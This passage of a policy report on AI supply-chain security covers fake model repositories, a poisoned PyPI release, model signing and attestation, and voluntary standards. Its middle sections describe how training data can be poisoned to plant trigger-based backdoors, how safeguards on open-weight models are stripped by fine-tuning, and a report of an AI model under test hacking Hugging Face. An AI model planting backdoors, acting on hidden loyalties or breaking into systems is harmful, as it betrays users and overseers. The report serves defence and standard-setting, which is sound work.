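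Attackers can also spread malware through model repositories without using pickle. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer identified malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a Hugging Face repository that imitated a real OpenAI model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a loading program. On Windows, that program fetched software that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

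The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Popularity is evidently not a safe way to choose a model, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation.

The third incident involved LiteLLM, a software library that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They searched for passwords, cloud credentials and encryption keys, and sent what they found to the attacker.

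LiteLLM's developers believe the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their build process. The attacker apparently obtained a maintainer's credentials and uploaded the malicious packages without going through the official build. The public source code did not contain the malicious code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the software) were safe because the image pinned its dependencies, meaning it named the exact version of each package instead of accepting the newest. Many of the people at risk had LiteLLM only because another package, such as a framework for building agents, had installed it.

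According to OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. An AI system wrote that summary, so the figures may be unreliable. They could still be right for a 40-minute window, since automated build systems install fresh packages all day.

Attackers can also target the websites that distribute models. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face, one such site, in July 2026. An intruder who could change the files on a site like this could pass altered files to everyone who downloads them.

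### The 250-document experiment

Attackers can poison training data without breaking into anything, because developers collect much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from organisations including the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount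 of data.

The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size.

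The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the share of the training data was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The table's last column shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need if success required controlling 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier research.

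| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

One person could write 250 web pages in a week or so, but 155,000 would take an organised campaign and would be easier to notice. If the number of pages needed to poison a model stays constant as its dataset grows, a larger dataset doesn't protect it. More data may even help the attacker, because developers have to accept it from more sources.

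Spot checks are also almost useless because the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. If every document in the largest dataset were 1,000 tokens long, there would be 260 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

### What the experiment did and did not test

Souly and colleagues also tested a different attack, in which they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

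They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the models would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, they found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Getting a model to answer harmful requests is closer to what a real attacker would want than making it produce gibberish, but the attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is usually less exposed than the web.

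The main experiment tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. A subtler one, such as an agent that leaks data only in certain companies, might need more poisoned examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few samples can poison language models "of any size", which goes beyond what anyone has tested.

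Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the further training that turns a raw language model into a commercial assistant. Earlier studies disagree on this. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, and a filter for gibberish would probably have removed these documents.

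But getting text into a training set does seem possible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the text ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data. Users could then use it to get around the model's safeguards.

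Developers can record where each training document came from and when they collected it. If someone later finds that a source was poisoned, the developer can tell which models trained on it, although the record won't detect poisoned data by itself. Filtering the training data and fine-tuning on clean data may also help, but nobody yet knows how much.

### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions, suppliers and licences. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. The two dominant formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both can describe much the same things, but organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for tracking vulnerabilities.

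Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, recount how volunteers extended SPDX to AI. A working group started in 2021 and held weekly online meetings open to anyone. By May 2024 it had met 82 times with 92 participants, though only 20 of them had come more than six times. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. (The authors' own breakdown, 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets, adds up to 38.)

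The group made only 11 fields compulsory because it expected people to give up on a longer form. It published two trial versions, accepted 16 of the 20 changes outsiders proposed, and released the final version in SPDX 3.0 in April 2024.

Rajbahadur and colleagues argue that open groups can move faster than formal standards bodies, which they say take 24 to 36 months to produce an ISO standard. Their own project took about three years, so any time saving is hard to see. A clearer advantage of the open process is that software makers could try the format and object to it before it was final.

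### What governments ask for

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, listing 50 elements in seven groups (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when, and their digital signature |
| Whole system | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use |
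| Models | 13 | Version, producer, hash of the weights, earlier models it came from |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, licence, whether it contains personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | 4 | Controls in place, certificates, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Robustness measures, time to resolve incidents |

The elements are not mandatory, and some require very little information. An author who doesn't know a model's version or hash can enter "unknown", and a link to the publisher's documentation is enough to cover the model's training.

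Two months later, the US agency CISA and partners from more than a dozen countries updated their guidance for all software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) advises organisations to request these lists from suppliers and produce a new one for every release. New elements include a hash for each component and a signature from the list's author.

CISA's guidance covers AI software but adds no elements specific to it, and refers readers to the G7 document instead. It also lets authors leave out files that aren't code. A file of weights in a safe format is arguably not code, so a supplier could follow the guidance and still omit the weights, which are the most important part of an AI system.

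### How complete are the lists in practice?

There seems to be no reliable count of how many companies produce AI bills of materials. The nearest evidence concerns how complete such lists would be. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate a list from public information for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads.

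Every list had all the fields that the format requires. This reflects the tool more than the publishers, because those fields mostly identify the model and give the document its basic structure. The AI-specific fields, such as a model's limitations and safety risks, were mostly thin or empty. Better software cannot fill these gaps, because the publishers never provided the information.

### Does listing a component show that it is sound?

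The agencies that promote bills of materials acknowledge their limits. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that a bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient", and CISA describes one as merely "data about software components". The attackers behind the fake OpenAI model copied OpenAI's description almost in full, so a tool that filled in the fields from that description would have produced a plausible bill of materials for a repository containing malware.

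These lists are meant to save time once somebody has found a fault. After the LiteLLM attack, an organisation with up-to-date lists could have searched them for the two bad versions. Others had to search their build logs, and LiteLLM published scripts from volunteers to help them.

Component lists work less well for poisoned models. A software vulnerability usually gets a public notice with a version number, which companies can check against their lists. A backdoor gets no notice until someone discovers it, which may never happen. Lists of datasets would still be useful if a popular dataset turned out to be poisoned, but commercial developers rarely publish theirs.

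### What SLSA build levels attest

A company may also want evidence of how a component was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers this for software. It uses provenance, a record of the source code that went into a package, the system that built it, and how it was built.

| Build level | What a producer must do | What a user can conclude |
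|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Publish provenance for the package | How the package was supposedly built; the record may be easy to forge |
| 2 | Build on a hosted service that signs the provenance | The record came from that service, and nobody has changed it since |
| 3 | Use a service that isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from it | Even someone who controls one build would find it hard to forge the record |

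Checking provenance could have stopped the LiteLLM attack. The attacker uploaded the packages directly, so the packages should have lacked a valid record from the official build service, and an installer that required one would have rejected them. However, provenance records only protect users whose software checks them.

SLSA does not show that the source code is harmless. If a trusted programmer adds malicious code and the official service builds it, the package can still reach Level 3. A signed record of model training, treated as a kind of build, has the same limit. The record could prove which dataset went into the model, but the dataset might contain 250 poisoned documents.

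### One model from download to deployment

Suppose a company wants to sell the hospital an assistant that drafts replies to referral letters. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 20,000 example letters from a contractor, compresses it to run on a small server and installs it at the hospital. The table shows faults that could enter during these steps.

| Fault | Practice most likely to catch it | Practice that would probably miss it |
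|---|---|---|
| The company downloads an impostor's copy of the model | Checking the publisher's signature against a known identity | Comparing the file with a hash on the impostor's own page |
| The model file runs code when loaded | Accepting only data-only formats, and opening new files on an isolated machine | Testing the model's answers |
| The chat template or configuration is malicious | Reading both, and refusing code from the repository | A scanner that looks only for pickle |
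| The publisher's training data contained poison | None reliably; restricting the assistant's permissions limits the damage | A bill of materials, hashes and signatures |
| Someone at the contractor poisoned the example letters | Reading a random sample, and testing the model before and after fine-tuning | Checks on the base model |
| A software library has a malicious new version | Pinning versions and checking their hashes | Reading the library's public source code |
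| The model misbehaves only after compression | Testing the exact file that the hospital will run | Testing the full-size model |

The compression fault may sound far-fetched, but researchers have built models that behave normally at full size and maliciously once someone compresses them.

Sampling works much better for the contractor's letters than for web data, because the dataset is small. If someone had planted 250 bad examples among the 20,000, a reviewer who read 500 at random would have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, which is easy if the example answers a dangerous request but may be hard if it gives a slightly wrong dose.

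Most of the other practices take little work. One engineer could probably pin versions and set up a rule against pickle in a day or two. But a company that stays on an old version also misses security fixes, so it needs someone to review updates regularly and perhaps wait a few days before installing any that aren't urgent. PyPI removed the bad LiteLLM packages so quickly that even a one-day delay would have been enough to avoid them.

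The company can do little about poisoning of the base model, because it has no access to the original training data and its own fine-tuning may or may not weaken a backdoor. It can choose a publisher that documents its data and ask for an independent audit. It should also restrict the assistant's permissions, which limits the damage from both backdoors and prompt injection.

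## What counts as model tampering, and how can it be prevented or detected?

Checking a model's origin and pinning its version guards against much of what can go wrong before a company receives the model, but someone can still change it later on the company's own servers. Security specialists call this model tampering, and it is one of the threats listed in H.R. 9363. AI researchers often use the same term for a different problem, in which people who are free to change a model remove its safeguards.

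### One name for two problems

Suppose the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server. A contractor with a login replaces the model file with a version that leaks patient records. A stranger downloads the original model and retrains it to answer dangerous requests that its publisher had trained it to refuse.

The contractor and the stranger have both changed the weights, but the hospital has an approved version of the model and controls the computer that runs it. Its software can compare the contractor's file with the approved one and block it if they differ. A similar check would not stop the stranger, who owns the computer, may have the publisher's permission to modify the model, and already knows that the file has changed. The publisher can only act before release, by building in safeguards that are hard to remove or by keeping the weights private.

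*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as any modification of a model's weights or internal activations, authorised or not. The definition includes accidents, such as a hospital weakening a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the hospital's letters.

A standard that told developers only to "protect models against tampering" would therefore be ambiguous. A developer could sign every file correctly and still release a model whose safeguards someone with little expertise could remove in a few hours.

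### From a hash to a signed list

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, and a tiny change in the file gives a very different result. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit when stored in ASCII, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

A small change to a model also changes its hash. Suppose the hospital's model has 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 112 billion bits in all. An intruder flips one bit, changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.50390625, the next number that a common 16-bit format can hold. The model would almost certainly answer every test question as before, but about half the bits in the file's hash would change, and the hospital's software would detect the change within a minute or two.

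The hash doesn't show which weight changed or whether the change matters. It also changes after legitimate modifications. For example, if a supplier compresses the model to fit a small server, the publisher's hash no longer matches, and the hospital has to rely on the supplier for that step.

A hash is useful only if the attacker can't replace it along with the file, so publishers sign it. A signing program combines the hash with a private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

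The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 and formalised the format that June as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A single OMS signature covers the hashes of all the model's files, which can include configuration files and datasets as well as weights.

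Signing the whole list of files, rather than each file separately, protects against mixing files from different versions. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's faulty configuration file, and both signatures would be valid. With OMS, the combination fails verification because no signed list contains both files.

### Who holds the key

OMS lets publishers sign models with their company's keys, self-signed certificates, or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, nobody has to guard a permanent key. The signer logs in and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log is meant to stop a rogue insider from releasing a model under the company's name unnoticed. The company still has to watch the log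 for unexpected entries.

Staff from Google, Nvidia, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others, contributed to OMS. Fewer companies are known to use it. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, but Nvidia's description of its security process calls complete coverage of the catalogue an eventual goal. HiddenLayer, which helped to write the specification, says Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it too. Signatures protect customers only if someone checks them, and none of these sources reports how many customers do.

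Checking a model's signature takes a few commands, but Nvidia's procedure has a weak point. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* tells customers to download the certificate for checking the signature from the same catalogue service that supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace all three, although a customer who had saved the certificate months earlier would notice the change.

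The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, suggests that organisations adopt signing in three stages. They first put a basic signature on each model. They then link signatures into a chain, so that a buyer can trace a compressed or fine-tuned model back to the original. Finally, they add attestations, which are signed statements about the model. The chain would help the hospital with its compressed model by showing who had changed the publisher's version.

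### Proving which model is running

A signature check happens when a model file is loaded, but a hospital that pays for a hosted service never sees the file. It sends text to the supplier and gets text back, so it cannot check the signature itself. The supplier could be running a different model from the one it advertises, perhaps without knowing it.

Hardware attestation is meant to close this gap. The chip's maker builds a secret key into the chip. When the server starts, the chip computes hashes of the software and model that the server loads. The customer's computer sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and the hashes together. The customer's computer can then check the signature and compare the hashes with the approved ones. The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing an old response.

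This attestation shows what the chip loaded, so an attacker who can alter the chip's memory afterwards can make the attestation out of date. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI chips to check the code they execute. They also say that even when code is signed, an attacker may be able to smuggle data out by combining approved operations. One remedy they suggest is to approve only larger blocks of code that somebody has checked both alone and in combination.

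The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted thought this kind of hardware was important. Among all the projects they considered, they ranked confidential computing, which protects models and data inside the chip during processing, fourth. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

### Approving and recording changes

Integrity controls also have to cover the standing instructions given to a model, which are much easier to change than its weights. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. The weights were presumably untouched, so checking a hash of the model file would not have revealed the change.

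Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve any new model before it goes into use, and that someone independent confirm that it matches the approved version. A log should record who approved the model, what tests they ran and how they intended it to behave. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that an attacker who replaces the model's instructions could put the trigger for an existing backdoor in the new ones.

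Two-person approval works poorly against senior executives. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls and find a business reason for unusual access. A log can still help if it is stored where they can't edit it.

The table shows how these checks would deal with five changes.

| What happened | Signature check before loading | Attestation | Two approvals and a log |
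|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changed one weight in the stored file | Catches it | Catches it | Little help, because the intruder asked nobody |
| An operator loaded a cheaper model than the customer paid for | No help if the operator controls the check | Catches it | No help if the operator controls the log |
| An employee changed the standing instructions | Catches it only if the instructions are on the signed list | Catches it only if the chip hashes the instructions | Should catch it |
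| An insider signed a poisoned model with the company's key | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it |
| The training data contained poison that nobody noticed | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

In the last case, suppose an attacker puts 250 poisoned documents on the web and the developer trains a model on them. The developer hashes the finished files and signs the list. The hospital downloads the model, and the signature is valid. The server's chip attests to the right hash, and the log records that two honest engineers approved the release. Every check works correctly but misses the backdoor, because each one compares the model with the version the developer signed, which already contained it.

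In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, Sharif notes that signing stored files covers neither the origin of the training data nor the model's outputs. The draft proposes a chain of signatures from the data to each answer. This would help investigators trace a bad answer to its source but, like SLSA's build records, wouldn't show that the data was clean.

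### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. They divide attacks on integrity by purpose into sabotage, which makes a model worse (for instance, less capable or slower), and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. A model might have a systematic political bias, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. It might have a backdoor. Or it might have a "secret loyalty", meaning it works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. They consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat, though they think current models cannot scheme for somebody in this way.

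Banerjee and Aarne worry less about attackers who edit weights directly. Setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model's error rate jump compared with earlier saved versions. This argument covers only crude damage, because an attacker who carefully fine-tuned a stolen copy could add a backdoor and leave the error rate almost unchanged. They treat that as a separate attack, the model swap, and their main defense is to sign the model at every stage of development.

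They propose four layers of defence:

- Infrastructure security keeps attackers away from the weights, the training data and the filters that screen the data.
- Data auditing looks for poisoned material and records where all the data came from.
- Model auditing tests the finished model's behaviour and scans its internals.
- AI control assumes that the other layers may have failed, so it monitors the model in use and restricts what it can do.

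No layer of defense is reliable alone. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that caught 99.9% of poisoned documents would force an attacker to plant 250,000 of them instead of 250, which would still be only about 0.0003% of the training data for a very large model. They argue that filters therefore need to be extraordinarily accurate, though a thousandfold increase in the attacker's work could also be seen as a good result for one layer. Some poison is harder to filter, however. They cite an attack that got past a screening model even though the researchers had told the model exactly how the attack worked.

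### A NIST standard in three levels

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST and its AI centre to turn these defences into voluntary standards with three levels, corresponding to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. NIST would first write the level for defending against criminal groups and insiders, then the level for defending against ordinary state operations. The top level would have to wait for technology that doesn't exist yet.

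During a model's development, the standards would cover records of data and versions, access controls, approvals by several people, and monitoring for insider threats. Once the model is in use, the developer would have to show which model and instructions were running and regularly check the weights against a signed hash. Banerjee and Aarne would put all this in the same standard as protection against theft, so that companies don't face two overlapping sets of rules.

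They acknowledge that many of the measures slow researchers down, and expect this to discourage companies from adopting them. Splitting the work on data filters between separate teams, so that no insider knows the whole system, may also make the filters worse.

The hardest problem is protecting a model during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A developer could save the model after each step, but for a model with a trillion two-byte weights trained for 100,000 steps (illustrative figures), the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would also like to save other data from each step. Alternatively, an auditor could repeat part of the training and compare results, but this requires training to give exactly the same result each time, which it usually doesn't.

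RAND's levels may also be the wrong scale for integrity. An attacker's budget and staff matter for theft because a thief has to break in, but someone can poison public web pages without breaking in. One person carried out the attack on DeepSeek R1 that Banerjee and Aarne cite as a real example. Unless the standard set separate requirements for data, a company could meet the controls for SL4 and still be vulnerable to an amateur with a website.

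### Safeguards that have to survive modification

None of these controls applies to an outsider who modifies a downloaded model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the usual safeguards also fail, because users can switch off filters that run alongside the model and the developer can't monitor how they use the model.

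The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it either once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the modified model with everyone else. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Tse and colleagues think that for the largest models the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes expensive hardware and skill.

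Researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards are harder to remove. Testers usually measure how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, where each step uses a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have found that even the best fail after several hundred steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure is in examples and the second is in steps. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples.

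Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such results comparable. They applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and modification. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost its knowledge is of little use to a criminal.

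Every model failed, and each one's worst score was above 0.74, with most considerably higher. The best defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the defended model answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

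The researchers also tried a deliberately weak attack. One defence cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under this attack but made little difference under the full attack. A developer who chose to test with the weak attack could therefore truthfully publish an excellent result.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model contains less dangerous knowledge if someone disables its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with text about biological threats. In one version of their filter, a keyword list flagged around 8% of the documents in the main dataset, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. A stricter version removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

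The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subject and about as well on others. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. These models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtering.

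But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models had originally trained on, and the tests took about 17 hours on two graphics chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would cost about $50, assuming that the 17 hours covered all four of O'Brien and colleagues' runs. If each run took that long, the cost would be nearer $170, which most people able to do the work could still afford.

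A filtered model can still use dangerous information it receives, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that an added safeguard helped, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medical text as a harmless stand-in to compare filtering training data with "unlearning", in which developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, restoring the missing knowledge took up to ten times as much computing after filtering as after unlearning, and filtering's advantage grew with model size.

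Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested models that work with protein sequences instead of language. They left viral proteins out of the training data and then measured what it cost to restore the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, restoring that model's performance took less than half a percent of the computing used to train it.

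| Source | Safeguard | Largest model in the main tests | What the testers spent | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Training to keep refusals in place | 8 billion weights | 40 settings per modification | Failed on every model |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered text | 6.9 billion | Up to 10,000 steps; about 17 hours on two chips | More than ten times as long as added safeguards |
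| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Filtered text | 1.8 billion | Enough computing to match an unfiltered model | Up to ten times as long as unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtered protein data | 3 billion | 12 to 20 hours of one chip's time | Almost fully reversed |

Filtering is clearly the best of these methods, but the dollar figures are a better guide to security than the number of steps. An attacker's main obstacle may be finding suitable data and knowing how to use it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates assume the attacker has both the data and the knowledge, and nobody seems to have measured how many would-be attackers are stopped by lacking them.

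Researchers can sometimes trace modified versions of a model after its release. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks hidden in the weights and statistical tests of whether two models share an ancestor. A model-sharing website could use these methods to find altered copies of a dangerous model, but the methods don't affect copies on private computers.

### Tampering requirements that are ready for a standard

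A standard could already require publishers to sign a list that covers weights, configuration files and chat templates, and to sign again after every conversion. It could also require users' software to refuse to load anything that fails the signature check. An auditor could test this in an hour by changing one weight in a copy of the model and seeing whether a test server loads it.

Approval by two people, with a log that neither can edit, is also ready and should cover standing instructions as well as weights. Most companies can regularly check a running model against its signed hash. Chips can't yet provide attestation that holds up when an attacker controls the host computer or can open the server. Proof that nobody interfered with a training run is even further away.

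"Safeguards shall resist removal" would be a bad requirement for open-weight models today, because no developer could honestly claim to meet it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

A standard could instead require developers to try removing the safeguards before release and publish what they tried, what it cost and how capable the model remained. This requirement would change normal practice, since Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. When deciding whether to release the weights, the developer should then assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that the level of dangerous capability that triggers extra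 precautions should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Companies that adapt these models should also be required to repeat the safety tests on the finished version. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, so the publisher's results no longer apply once a company fine-tunes the model on the hospital's letters.

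## Did standards that stayed voluntary improve security elsewhere?

A standard could already ask developers to sign their models and to test before release whether the safeguards can be removed, but it would protect nobody if developers ignored it. Computer security has had voluntary standards for more than twenty years, and researchers have closely studied a similar safety programme in the chemical industry. These cases are probably the best guide to how AI companies would respond to a voluntary standard.

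### Adoption, compliance and results

People who say that a standard "works" may mean that many organisations have adopted it, that those organisations meet its requirements, or that they suffer fewer incidents as a result. A hospital can formally adopt a standard but leave its old servers unpatched, or meet every requirement and still lose its records to an attack that the standard doesn't cover.

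Organisations choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, which makes it hard to tell whether the standard reduces incidents. A hospital with a good security team is more likely to seek a certificate, and would have had fewer break-ins even without one. This self-selection can also make a standard look worse than it is, if organisations adopt it because attackers have already got in.

The cleanest remedy is a lottery. If more organisations want help with a standard than a programme can afford, the organisers can draw names and later compare winners with losers. Where nobody has run a lottery, researchers often compare changes over time, a method called difference in differences:

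effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

Suppose 10% of future adopters and 20% of other organisations have an incident in one year. After the first group adopts the standard, the rates are 6% and 16%. Adopters are now less than half as likely as the others to have an incident, but both rates fell by 4 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the standard is zero. The method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the standard.

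Both methods need incident figures for organisations that didn't adopt the standard. Those are scarce in security, where victims often keep quiet.

### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 to help companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, manage attacks on their computers. The 2018 version lists 108 outcomes to aim for. No law requires private companies to use the framework.

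By October 2021 people had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Surveys also suggest wide use. Of 100 small and medium-sized technology businesses that answered one government survey, 63 used the framework. In a poll of experts at energy companies, 71% said their company used it. But people who use the framework are probably more likely to answer questions about it, and when the Department of Agriculture surveyed about 350 representatives of the food sector, it got too few replies to be useful.

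Nine federal agencies look after the 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reported that none of them had measured how much their sectors used the framework. By November 2021, agencies had measured use in three sectors, had started on four and had taken no steps for the other nine.

Even those three results are weaker than they sound. The Department of Defense found that about 95% of the contracts it counted contained a clause requiring security controls that match parts of the framework. The clause shows what contractors promised, but the department's inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department did not always track whether they kept the promise.

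Agencies could identify improvements in only two sectors. One was water, where 146 utilities raised the share of the framework's activities they carried out from 38% to 50% over three assessments. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and these 146 utilities had volunteered, received technical help and reported their own progress. GAO gives no figures for similar utilities that did not receive help, or for break-ins at either group.

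GAO has since marked most of its recommendations as carried out, in some cases even though the agency hadn't found an answer. It closed the food-sector recommendation after the Department of Agriculture concluded that the extent of adoption was unknown, partly because companies were unwilling to share information. According to the updated page for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), the Treasury still hadn't identified a way to measure improvements at financial firms by February 2026, and says it has no authority to make the firms answer.

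The director of the AI centre in H.R. 9363 would have much the same job as the nine agencies, with no more power to demand answers. The bill's promise of confidentiality might persuade some companies to talk, but it wouldn't give the director a way to measure improvement, and several of the agencies lacked one too.

All 12 organisations that the auditors interviewed for the 2020 report used at least part of the framework, and they reported benefits such as spotting risks they had missed. But more than a decade after the framework was published, there is no good estimate of how many incidents it has prevented.

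### Cyber Essentials

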